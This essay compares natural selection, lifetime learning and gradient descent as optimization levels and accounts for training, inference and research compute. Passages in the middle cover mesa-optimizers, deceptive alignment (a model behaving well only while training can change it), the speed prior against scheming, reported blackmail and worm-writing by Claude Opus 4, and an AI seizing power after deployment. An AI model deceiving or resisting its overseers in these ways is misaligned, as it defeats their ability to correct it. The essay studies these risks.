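# Evolution, lifetime learning and pretraining as levels of optimization, and which biological costs match training or inference compute

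## Natural selection, lifetime learning and model training: the terms and the question

Natural selection shapes animals' minds across generations by changing the genes they inherit, while learning changes an individual's brain within its lifetime. To make a large language model, the kind of AI system behind current chatbots and software agents, engineers choose the design of a neural network and use a training procedure to adjust billions of numbers inside it. The network then runs with those numbers fixed. Researchers who compare brains with AI models disagree about which of the two biological processes training resembles, or whether it resembles either. The disagreement matters most when they try to draw conclusions about machines from the resources that animals use to think.

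### Natural selection

The animals in a population carry different variants of many genes. Mutation adds new variants, and sexual reproduction reshuffles the existing ones. If carriers of a variant leave more surviving offspring than other animals, that variant tends to make up a larger share of the next generation's gene pool. Suppose that 10% of a population carries a variant (one copy each, to keep the arithmetic simple) and that carriers leave 5% more offspring than the rest. The expected share in the next generation is 0.10 × 1.05 / (0.10 × 1.05 + 0.90), or about 10.4%. The mix changes without any individual animal changing, because some animals die early or fail to breed while others do not. Chance also affects the mix, and can eliminate a useful variant while few animals carry it.

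Genes affect behavior indirectly. The neuroscientist Zador (2019) points out in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that a mammal's genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. The genome holds rules for wiring the brain during growth, and selection acts on those rules. Some of them produce more or less finished behavior. Spiders hunt from birth, and young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own.

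### Learning within a life

Biologists usually reserve "learning" for changes caused by experience. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* defines it as a change in the nervous system that results from experience and shows up in behavior. Much of the change happens at synapses, the connections between neurons, which grow stronger or weaker with use. Under a Hebbian rule, for instance, a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides are active together.

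Learning rarely starts from nothing. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, maps an animal's surroundings with place cells, each of which becomes active when the animal is in a particular spot. Zador notes that this map emerges the first time rat pups explore an open space outside the nest, so the capacity to form one must be innate. The contents of the map still depend on where the pup has been.

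Most of what an animal has learned is lost when it dies, because learning does not change the genes it passes on. What survives is what others have picked up from it by teaching or imitation. Pope writes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that when a human generation ends, the balance of gene variants has shifted slightly, some of what people learned is lost, and some has reached the young through culture. Below, "lifetime learning" means the changes in one animal's brain through its own experience.

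### Gradient descent

In an artificial neural network, numbers called weights (or parameters) play roughly the role of synapse strengths. The network multiplies its input by weights and adds up the results, layer after layer, to produce an output. The standard method for setting the weights is gradient descent, also called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because each step uses a random sample of the data. Each step measures the error on the sample, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

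A network with two weights is enough to show one update. Its weights are w₁ = 1.0 and w₂ = 0.5, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

1. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, the output is 1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The correct answer is 3, so the error is −1 and the squared error is 1.
2. The slope of the squared error with respect to each weight is twice the error times the input which that weight multiplies. That gives −2 for w₁ and −4 for w₂. A negative slope means that raising the weight lowers the squared error.
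3. With a step size of 0.05, w₁ rises by 0.1 to 1.1 and w₂ rises by 0.2 to 0.7.
4. The same input now produces 2.5, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.25.

Training a language model repeats this for billions of weights over trillions of pieces of text. Each update changes one network directly, whereas selection in the gene-pool example changed the proportions of genes among many animals.

AI researchers and neuroscientists use the word "learning" differently. AI researchers apply it to any process that extracts regularities from data and stores them in a network's weights. Neuroscientists exclude wiring that genes produce without any experience. As Zador observes, "lifetime" and "experience" have no clear meaning for an artificial network, so there is no obvious way to apply the neuroscientists' distinction to one. Calling gradient descent "learning" therefore does not establish that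 it corresponds to the learning an animal does during its lifetime.

### How a language model reaches its users

Pretraining is the first and usually longest phase of training. Software splits a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. Gradient descent reduces the prediction error. Developers then commonly fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, still by predicting text, before using reinforcement learning. In this last phase, the model produces answers to a prompt, an automatic check or a grader scores them, and weight updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers increasingly seek improvements in the phases after pretraining, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the International AI Safety Report.

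In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the model can still get better at a task from the text it is given. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists a few invented words with their meanings, the model may go on to use those words correctly. What it has learned exists only in the text and the network activity it produces, so it is gone in the next conversation unless someone supplies the text again.

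Networks other than language models can also learn with fixed weights. *Fast learning without synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks* describes simulated networks of neurons that communicate by brief pulses. An initial round of optimization prepares the networks for a range of tasks. They then learn a new task from that range without changing any parameters, and the adaptation occurs in their ongoing activity.

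### Outer and inner processes

An outer process searches for and shapes an inner one, which then does its own computing or learning. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* illustrates this with an AI that plays Pac-Man. The inner algorithm turns screen pixels into moves, and the outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it plays better. For the human brain, the outer algorithm is natural selection, which edits the brain's algorithm through the genome.

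*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower pair of terms. The "base optimizer" is the training process, and a "mesa-optimizer" is a trained model that itself searches among options for those that score well on some objective it contains. Evolution produced plants, which do not search in this sense, and humans, who do at least some of the time and whose objectives differ from reproductive success. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

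"Outer" and "inner" are also relative. Lifetime learning is an inner process compared with natural selection, but an outer process compared with the habits and knowledge it builds. This makes gradient descent hard to place, as CuriousApe11 (2023) noted in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong. Selection shaped the brain's architecture and its learning rules, whereas AI engineers choose the architecture by hand and choose gradient descent as the learning rule. That would make gradient descent look more like a product of selection than like selection itself. In the spiking-network experiments, however, the outer process stands in for evolution, development and earlier learning all at once, so one machine process may cover the work of several biological ones.

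### Training, inference and research compute

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Training compute is used to change a model's weights, and inference compute is used to run a model whose weights are fixed. The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute of that phase as the sum of generating answers, evaluating them with a reference copy of the model, and updating the weights. Much of this is running a model, but it still counts as training compute because its purpose is to change the weights.

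Two estimates cover most cases. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

- running the model takes about 2N operations per token;
- training it takes about 6ND operations in total.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out this accounting in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when a token passes forward through the network, so the forward pass takes 2N operations per token. (The two-weight network above needs four operations, if adding the first product to zero counts as one.) Training adds a backward pass, which computes the slopes. According to *CWM* (2025), this pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because each layer needs slopes with respect to its weights, to update them, and with respect to its inputs, to continue the calculation into the previous layer.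 The total is about 2N + 4N = 6N operations per training token.

*Apertus* (2025) reports a more detailed count of 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining the open language model of the same name, which has 70 billion parameters. The shortcut 6ND gives the same figure for about 16 trillion tokens. Running a model of that size takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, a tiny fraction of the training compute. But inference compute grows with use. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so total inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training.

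Both estimates leave out some computation. N excludes the table that converts tokens into numbers, and it counts only the active weights in models that use part of their weights for each token. A more important omission is attention, the operation by which the network relates a token to earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model GPT-3, ignored attention because it typically made up less than 10% of the total, but that no longer holds for long texts. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the length-dependent part equals 2N when the number of tokens in the text is twelve times the network's width, or about 98,000 tokens for a network 8,192 numbers wide. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) keeps the factor of six for training but adds terms for text length and vocabulary. The correction is particularly relevant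 to in-context learning, since a model that learns from a long text has to do this extra computation.

Research compute is a third category. It covers experiments, tuning and discarded runs, but not the final training run of the model a company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3% over roughly the following year. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Even so, comparing evolution with a single training run leaves out most of what these companies spent on R&D compute.

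### Four biological costs

On the animal side there are four costs to keep apart:

- Running the brain takes energy, which the animal has to find as food.
- Delay before acting can be fatal. A mouse that deliberates under the shadow of a diving hawk may not finish deliberating.
- Learning during life takes energy and time, and it involves mistakes. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and a competitor that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally good, the first species wins, because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. Learning pays only if it leads to better adult performance, for example where the location of food differs from one animal's surroundings to the next.
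- Selection costs lives and offspring. A population adapts because some of its members die early or leave fewer descendants.

The energy and the delay together make up the running cost, for both brains and models. They have separate entries because energy use can rise without a longer delay, as when a brain puts more neurons to work at the same time. Selection differs from the other entries because its cost is spread across a population, while an individual animal bears the costs of running its brain, hesitating and learning.

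Costs also differ in whether they act as a penalty or a cap. With a penalty, each extra unit of computation reduces the score, whether the score is surviving offspring or success in training. A cap forbids computation beyond a limit, but computation within the limit doesn't reduce the score. A network with a fixed number of layers has a cap on how many steps it can take per token. It would face a penalty if training subtracted something from its score for every step.

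### The question and what depends on it

Which of the four costs correspond to training compute, which to inference compute, and does AI training put the same pressure on a model that any of them put on animals? The answer depends partly on whether gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, to lifetime learning, to something between them, or to neither. It matters for the speed prior, a proposal in AI safety to prefer, in theory or in training, programs that take fewer steps to run. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* argues that a program which behaves well in training only to pursue its own objectives later has to use computation on scheming, so a preference for less computation would tend to eliminate it. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that a time penalty would work against models that contain their own search for good actions. *Musings on the Speed Prior*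 cites the brain, with reservations, as evidence for such a preference, on the grounds that brains have plenty of local memory but are slow at serial computation, which should favor fast algorithms among those a brain can learn. That is a claim about lifetime learning, but the same passage later refers to the prior that "selected" humans, and *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* restates the argument as one about natural selection. The two versions concern different costs, and each supports a penalty on a model's computation only if AI training has a counterpart to its cost.

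## The view that gradient descent corresponds to natural selection

The version of the speed argument that appeals to natural selection assumes that training a model resembles evolving a species. AI safety researchers have compared the two for years, mostly to discuss what goals a trained model might have. Selection favored ancestors who left many descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. If training resembles selection, training a model to be helpful might also produce a model with aims of its own.

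The comparison pairs the parts of the two processes like this:

| Natural selection | Training a model |
|---|---|
| Genome | Weights |
| Reproductive fitness | Score in training |
| A generation | An update to the weights |
| An animal's lifetime | A run of the model with its weights fixed |
| The drives in an animal's brain | The objective a trained model pursues, if it has one |
| The ancestral environment | The training data and tasks |
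| A new environment, such as a modern city | Use after training |

Pairing a lifetime with an inference run matters most for comparing costs, because it counts all of an animal's thinking and learning as inference compute. The genome stays fixed during a lifetime, as the weights do during a run. A generation matches an update less closely, because a generation includes many genomes, each in its own animal, while an update evaluates a single set of weights on a sample of data.

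### How one search produces another

Hubinger and colleagues call the score that gradient descent uses the "base objective". A trained network can do well on it without being a mesa-optimizer, which is a model that does its own searching. Similarly, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. A network that does search has its own objective, called a "mesa-objective", which the programmers did not write and may not know.

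Training could in principle fill a network with ready-made responses and leave it nothing to search for. Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to show when that becomes inefficient. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training can apply P bits in total. The environment presents N situations, each of which calls for a completely different policy, or way of acting. Building an algorithm that can do x bits of searching on its own uses up f(x) of the P bits. Training has to spread the rest over all N situations, but the algorithm can spend its whole x on the situation in front of it. The total for each situation is therefore

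(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest.

Suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², an arbitrary choice that makes stronger search increasingly hard to build. With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and advance tuning supplies another 997.5 bits per situation. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, and tuning supplies another 75 bits per situation. With 200 situations, the best x is 100, which leaves nothing for tuning.

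Hubinger and colleagues argue that plants have simple responses because selection has to prepare them for an enormous range of circumstances, whereas an animal with a nervous system can work out how to respond to the circumstances it is in. They also expected many networks of 2019 to be collections of well-tuned heuristics, because developers spent far more compute on training those networks than on running them.

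They call this a toy model, and one of its assumptions looks wrong for language models. It assumes that no two situations have anything in common, so tuning for one doesn't help with the others. But much of what a network learns from one text, such as grammar or arithmetic, helps with the next, so advance tuning is more useful than the formula implies.

### Why the inner objective can miss the outer one

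Training scores a network by what it does, and an objective inside the network affects the score only through behavior. With θ for the weights and π_θ for the policy that results from them, Hubinger and colleagues write this as

θ* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Training searches for the weights whose policy does best on the base objective on average, and the network adopts the policy that does best on its own mesa-objective. Two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy during training get the same score. Suppose agents earn a reward for reaching a door, and every door in their training mazes is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will do equally well until they enter a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

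Human drives fit this pattern. Food, company and sex correlated with reproduction in the ancestral environment, and they are much easier to pursue directly. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Drives such as avoiding pain save the brain that work and free it for planning. Early humans also could not observe DNA, so a desire to spread it would have required an inborn concept of DNA.

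### What human behavior shows about goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rest part of their case against building superintelligent AI on this example. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people care about things that used to lead to reproduction but hardly care about spreading their genes. Sperm and egg banks pay their donors, whereas someone intent on spreading their genes would pay the bank. Most tyrants didn't use their power to have thousands of children. Births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023.

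Yudkowsky and Soares add a thought experiment about a medical treatment that replaces the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery. The treatment prevents all illness and leaves the person's personality unchanged. They expect parents would come to want it for their children, which would show that parents value the children and not the DNA. If AIs end up caring about kindness the way people care about genetic fitness, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AIs to invent things that are to kindness what birth control is to reproduction.

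*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a critical forum post, objects that selection acts on heritable traits, regardless of which molecule carries them. An animal with extra copies of its genome in every cell would have more DNA but no more descendants, so selection would not favor it. Parents who accepted the treatment and still wanted children who resembled them would be trying to pass on the heritable traits that selection acts on. The post concludes that humans are partly aligned with selection.

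This seems right about the thought experiment, but it weakens the other evidence less. People with ample food and medicine who choose to have one child or none are not maximizing their descendants under any definition of a gene. One commenter on the post thinks that humans have babies at a rate far above chance but far below the optimum, and that whether to call this "aligned" depends on interpretation.

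### Goals and mechanism

The argument so far supports a claim about goals, that an outer optimization process can produce an inner one that pursues something else. People often add a claim about mechanism, that gradient descent works enough like natural selection for us to predict what training will do from the history of brains. Any inference from biological costs to the compute that models need depends on the claim about mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim about goals but accept only a weak version of the claim about mechanism.

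*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page from the book's website, describes both processes as optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters" to produce a required behavior. Most of the page is about their differences. Our ancestors had to cooperate and compete with other hunter-gatherers, while models learn to imitate text and solve artificial problems. Selection has to build a whole brain from a compact genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, so Yudkowsky and Soares infer that selection favors simple solutions much more strongly. They also think selection has an advantage because it can try different ways of constructing an organism, whereas gradient descent sets the parameters of a fixed design.

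Honesty is one of their examples. Early humans had to look honest before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe, and a small number of genes cannot encode complete instructions for lying. Genes that made people actually care about honesty solved the problem with much less information. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns in a model, so the model can learn to sound honest without caring about honesty.

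*Human Values Are Contingent*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, offers a similar guess about empathy. An ancestral primate could predict other primates by using its own brain as a template, and it came to feel some of what it imagined them feeling, which may be why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. A language model doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use as a template, so it has to build its picture of people from scratch.

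Yudkowsky and Soares caution against generic biological analogies. For example, they call it a stretch to place the language models of early 2023 at the level of an insect or a lizard, because gradient descent is so different from natural selection.

The differences between gradient descent and natural selection are treated as evidence against the hope that AIs will become kind as humans did, but not against the fear that AIs will miss their target as humans did. This seems inconsistent, though it is partly defensible. Human evolution is enough to show that an outer process can succeed without instilling its target, whatever the differences in mechanism. Kindness is a particular outcome that needs particular causes, so those differences could prevent it. But one example cannot show how often outer processes miss their targets, or by how much, and the differences matter a great deal for both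 questions.

The analysis by Hubinger and colleagues suggests that the human case exaggerates the difficulty in one respect. They attribute part of the gap between human aims and genetic fitness to what they call an information funnel, meaning that selection can specify a brain only through DNA, and early humans could not make up for this by learning about genes through their senses. Deep learning has no such funnel, and the text that language models train on contains many descriptions of what developers want.

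They also warn that a model might use this information to learn what the base objective is without adopting it, and then behave well only while training could still modify the model. They call this deceptive alignment. Early humans could not have done the same under natural selection, because they did not know about it.

### Whether the differences matter

Zack Davis wrote the dispute as a dialogue, *The Standard Analogy*, between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia. Doomimir says human evolution is the only known case in which an outer optimization loop produced general intelligence. He grants that gradient descent differs from natural selection but doesn't think the differences are "relevant to the morals I draw".

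Simplicia argues that gradient descent leaves far fewer possibilities open than natural selection does. Natural selection acts only on which genes spread, so many different drives could have met its standard. Developers can supply as much guidance as they like, including billions of examples of the output they want for a given input. She cites a network trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers examined its internals and found that it had learned a real algorithm for modular addition. "We train for X and get X," she says. Doomimir accepts the result but denies that it generalizes, because it covers one kind of data, one kind of test and one optimizer, none of which involved goals.

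She also proposes a different description of what selection did. People accept that farmers breed cows for milk, rather than for fitness with milk as a by-product. By the same standard, nature selected humans for mating, hunting, making allies and avoiding disease, and humans do care about those things. This makes the human case look more like a success, but that conclusion is a little too easy to reach, because one can always choose targets afterward to match the result.

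Prediction in advance would be a better test, which the dialogue goes on to discuss. Simplicia believes that aliens watching our ancestors could have foreseen that civilized humans would care about sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir replies that sane aliens could have, and that they could also foresee what today's chatbots will care about, which will be things humans have no words for.

Doomimir and Simplicia disagree about how much precision is necessary. Doomimir supposes that a survivable future requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, or hitting about one possibility in 10³⁰. Simplicia doubts that the target is so small, and compares the task to reconstructing a lost Shakespeare play, where a good approximation would still be worth having. Human evolution does not help decide between them, because no designer was trying to hit a target.

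### Breeders and developers

Developers have targets, and choose the text, tasks and rewards. Some critics therefore want the analogy to use selective breeding instead of natural selection. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the selfish machine* calls the contrast between blind and guided selection the most important of several differences between biological evolution and the evolution of AI. It explains the contrast through domestication, as Darwin did when he introduced "methodical selection" by breeders before turning to nature.

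Comparing training to breeding instead of natural selection changes the test for success. Breeders selected dogs for living and working with people, and most dogs do that well, so it would be odd to call them a failure because they don't maximize their descendants. Likewise, a model can succeed without pursuing its training score in every imaginable situation. It should be judged by whether it behaves as its developers intended, and how far beyond the training tasks it keeps doing so. Simplicia is hopeful about that as well. She would expect dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty to stay roughly loyal as they became more intelligent than people.

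Gradient descent even has advantages over breeding. As Simplicia observes, nobody is going to breed an animal that speaks perfect English. Breeders have to wait for useful variation and work mostly with traits the animal already has, while each gradient update adjusts all the weights at once in a calculated direction.

Doomimir answers that breeders get surprises too. Selecting insects for small subpopulations led them to cannibalize larvae, when the intended result was restricted breeding. Selecting the chickens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbors lay less. Simplicia replies that such results surprise only a breeder who has not thought through which behavior the selection rewards.

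Defenders of the book argue that thinking it through is harder than this suggests, because traits can vary freely where selection doesn't constrain them. Tigers, for example, can be bright orange because their prey can barely tell orange from green. A dog breeder has some protection against unexpected traits because dogs vary in fairly familiar ways, but a neural network starts from random numbers. Critics respond that networks are biased toward simple functions, so their behavior outside the tests is far from arbitrary. This is a fair objection to the idea that untested behavior could be anything, but it leaves open whether the simplest function that fits the training data is the one the developers had in mind.

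Another defense of the analogy is based on what happens after training. Human drives stopped leading reliably to reproduction once technology gave people many new ways to satisfy them. An AI's options would grow in a similar way if it went from answering questions to being able to seize power. Developers could not test this change convincingly in advance, because the AI would not believe the test, just as no sane person would believe they had become emperor of the galaxy. Dog breeding doesn't show what would happen after such a change, because no dog has ever had more options than its owner.

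Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute that developers get what they train for in today's AIs. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* they argue that AIs steer in directions that "only mostly coincide with helpfulness", and that the gap becomes visible in unusual situations. Their examples include blackmail and the writing of worms (self-spreading programs) by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Any support these examples give their conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution.

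*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that the whole debate should rest on such evidence. Someone who wants to know how many people died in a particular war looks for reports from that war rather than the average over all wars. According to the post, an analogy with evolution may have been a reasonable basis for guesses about AI in 2005 but no longer is. A commenter offers a version of the argument that needs no analogy: when a process adjusts a very complicated object until its error is low, the low error does not show how the object achieves it, so nobody can be confident how the object will behave in new conditions without studying it further.

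The same post raises an objection that applies to breeding as much as to natural selection. Both produce genomes, and animals with similar genomes can grow up to want different things depending on their experiences, whereas a training run produces one particular AI. Perhaps no genome of reasonable size could guarantee an adult devoted to an abstract aim such as genetic fitness, whatever its surroundings. If so, humans' lack of this aim is very weak evidence about what developers can achieve by adjusting a mind directly. To face the equivalent of evolution's task, a developer would have to choose only a network's architecture and training settings and expect the right goals to follow, which no developer is trying to do.

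## The view that gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime

Choosing an architecture and training settings resembles how the genome shapes a brain, and adjusting the weights afterward resembles how experience changes it. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes based an alternative to the evolution analogy on this comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He wanted to predict how engineers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the range of abilities that people have.

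### What the evolution analogy requires

Byrnes says that the analogy has three ingredients:

- An outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, searches automatically for an inner one.
- The outer algorithm does most of the design work. People who look at the result don't know how it works, or even that it contains, say, a method for looking ahead through possible moves.
- The inner algorithm is the intelligence by itself. It can answer a question without the outer algorithm running, just as people can answer one without waiting for evolution to give them cleverer descendants.

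Byrnes argues that engineers won't build AGI in a way that combines all three, but he finds it plausible that they will combine two. Without the second ingredient, the search only tunes a few settings, such as the number of layers, inside an algorithm that people wrote and understand. Without the third, the system has to keep learning while it is in use. He thinks people work this way. Someone who works on a hard problem for ten minutes spends the last five using what they learned in the first five.

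This argument addresses a narrower claim than the one Hubinger and colleagues make about goals. An outer process can produce an inner one with its own objective even if people designed most of the system, and even if the learning never stops. Byrnes accepts this and expects difficult problems with inner goals under either analogy.

### The genome as training code

His preferred analogy pairs the parts differently:

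| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code for training and running a model |
| Lifetime learning | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |

In this view, the engineers who write the code take the place of evolution, so evolution does not appear in the table. The weights correspond to the brain's synapses instead of to the genome. An animal's learning therefore counts as training, and only its use of what it has already learned counts as inference.

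In replies to readers, Byrnes compared training the language model GPT-3 to the editing of synapses over a lifetime, and running it to a brain combining things it already knows. He wrote that someone who has never seen a banana hat would understand one immediately, but that nobody can learn linear algebra without lasting changes to their synapses.

One reader wanted to put evolution back as a top row, matched with the competition among code libraries in industry and research. Byrnes agreed that automated tuning of an AI's training settings would parallel evolution, but he didn't think this made the evolution analogy right, since people would still do most of the design.

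Another reader objected that training also shapes a network's large-scale organization, for example by turning its first layers into a vision system, much as natural selection laid out the regions of the brain. Byrnes guessed that a plan of the brain's regions takes hundreds or perhaps a few thousand bits, which engineers could supply by studying anatomy, by guessing, or by a limited automated search. Engineers may build AGI this way. But if they leave out such a plan, gradient descent has to produce the organization as well as the knowledge, so training does some of what the genome does for an animal.

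### Why search might be a costly way to find a learner

Byrnes argues that people would use automated search to build an image classifier but not a learning algorithm, because search suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. A classifier can label thousands of pictures a second, and it has to capture countless details about the shape and color of things like trucks. Running a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but the algorithm works by simple principles, such as that something seen once is likely to appear again.

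Testing a learning algorithm can take far longer than testing a classifier. At 1,000 pictures a second, a classifier completes a million tests in about 17 minutes. If a learning algorithm needs two weeks per test, a million tests on one cluster take about 38,000 years.

When tests are that slow, Byrnes expects programmers to step in, study each result, form a hypothesis about what went wrong and try it out on a small scale. A few dozen results also provide very little information, perhaps enough to tune some settings but not to design a new learning algorithm from scratch.

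Byrnes supports this with the history of engineering. People who wanted to build flying machines studied wings and aerodynamics, and did not run an automated search through generations of designs. A reader replied that machine learning differs from those fields because it already depends on massive automated search, and that trained models have improved greatly with little change in the algorithms that train them. Byrnes conceded that such precedents "only go so far".

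He also argued that a learner found by search would run slowly. Two language models with the same architecture run almost the same operations on a processor, even if one predicts English words and the other predicts pixels. But a program that sorts a list uses the processor quite differently from one that splits a signal into frequencies. Programmers and compilers (software that translates code into processor instructions) fit each program to the hardware, which requires knowing what the program does.

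They cannot do this for an algorithm hidden in billions of weights. If a network needs to store and look up items, training may build a clumsy imitation of memory out of matrix multiplications, even though the chip's own memory would be far faster. Byrnes expected the resulting learner to run slower than one written by people, possibly by orders of magnitude.

A reader estimated the slowdown at much less than a factor of ten for nearly any algorithm that people care about, arguing that engineers can choose an architecture whose basic operations suit their chips and training can then learn to combine those operations. Byrnes answered that an LSTM, an older type of network, could search through possible moves only by something like simulating a general-purpose computer step by step. He said newer architectures might do better, but people would have to invent them, which was his original point.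 Neither of them measured the slowdown, so its size is a guess.

Selection could shape neurons and circuits to suit the computation they perform, whereas gradient descent only sets the weights of a network whose operations engineers have already fixed. If this difference means the network needs much more compute each time it runs, that overhead has no close counterpart in animals.

### Ancestral and modern humans as two training runs

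Pope uses the lifetime comparison to argue against the argument from human goals, which treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. He points out that nobody was trained in the ancestral environment and then released into a modern city. People alive today grew up in today's world, and their brains keep learning from rewards and from errors in predicting what they will sense. He therefore describes ancestral and modern humans as different "training runs".

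Suppose a developer runs the same training code first on French text and then, starting again from random weights, on Japanese text. The developer can't learn from the second model how the first would handle Japanese, and would have to test the first model on Japanese text to find out. According to Pope, human history only allows comparisons between separately trained learners, so it cannot show how far a model's goals will shift between training and use.

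Pope's argument depends on treating the brain as the trained object. Selection adjusted the genome in the ancestral environment, and much the same genome now builds brains in cities, so someone who compares the genome to the weights can still describe this as one trained system in new surroundings. Pope's choice seems better for a question about goals, because an adult's particular wants are in the brain, as a model's are in its weights. The human case is still a warning for developers who reuse a training setup. A reward for sweet food led to sensible eating when sweet food meant fruit, but leads to different habits in someone who grows up with soft drinks.

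Some people also fit the original description fairly well. Many adults who had grown up without reliable contraception began using it when it became available. Their brains had learned much of what they wanted before their circumstances changed. Unlike a model with fixed weights, though, they kept learning afterward.

Pope adds that AI developers have no reason to copy evolution's two-level arrangement. He says each animal takes billions of learning steps for a single step of evolution. He judged from existing experiments that nested training was inefficient and that developers had better options.

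### Learning rules found by machines

Researchers have used nested training to find learning algorithms, which now allows a direct test of both Pope's judgment and Byrnes's arguments about compute. Byrnes wrote in 2021 that people, not automated search, had invented every well-known learning algorithm. He set aside GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt, which he didn't consider the right kind of learning for AGI. He allowed that there might be exceptions he hadn't heard of, but said none had led to state-of-the-art results.

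*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searched for a formula for the error that a reinforcement learning agent tries to reduce. Starting from scratch, the program rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the total reward it can expect from each situation. After each action, the agent moves its estimate for the previous situation toward the reward it just received plus its estimate for the new situation.

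Byrnes calculated that the formula contained at most 104 bits, a choice among 2¹⁰⁴ possibilities, or about 2 × 10³¹. That is a tiny part of the space of all algorithms, and the researchers had deliberately included known methods in it. Running the discovered algorithm would also take thousands of lines of code written by people.

The earlier *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) left more to the search. It used experience from many agents' lifetimes to learn a complete update rule, whereas previous work had kept human-designed estimates of future reward. Byrnes's historical claim was therefore too strong when he made it. His qualification still held in 2022, when *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported that searches with minimal built-in structure had not outperformed existing hand-made algorithms.

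Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, changed that with a system called DiscoRL. It works as follows:

1. A neural network called the meta-network serves as the learning rule. It takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and determines how the agent should change. Its weights start out random, so the first agents learn almost nothing useful.
2. A large population of agents learns under this shared rule, each in its own game.
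3. The system measures how well the agents perform and calculates a meta-gradient, which gives the change to the rule that would make its agents perform better.
4. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the rule and use it to train new agents from scratch, including in games that played no part in the search.

The researchers found one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, and then another, Disco103, using 103 games and other simulated environments. Oh and colleagues report that the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks. The rules also transferred to unfamiliar environments with very different observations and actions, and the search found better rules when it had more environments to learn from. Luo (2026) reports in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* that Disco103 surpassed PPO, a widely used human-designed algorithm, and achieved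 state-of-the-art results on two sets of games. Automated search has therefore produced a leading learning algorithm, which Byrnes thought had never happened.

The search took as much compute as Byrnes would have expected. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reports that finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips. Disco57 needed about 600 million steps of play per game to reach its best version, or 34.2 billion in total. Each agent ran for 20 million to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it. The search was feasible because the agents were small compared with language models and the games took little compute to simulate. An outer loop over complete pretraining runs of a large language model would take far more compute, and Byrnes's argument still applies there.

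His estimate of how little a search can learn is less convincing, because it fits a search that gets one score from each long run. A meta-gradient gives a direction of change for every weight in the rule, so it can provide far more information. The rule is also much larger than a formula of 104 bits. Luo describes two recurrent networks inside Disco103, with 128 and 256 units, whose internal connections require at least 131,000 weights. Many of those weights may be redundant, so their number doesn't measure how much the search discovered, but nobody can read the rule as they could read a formula.

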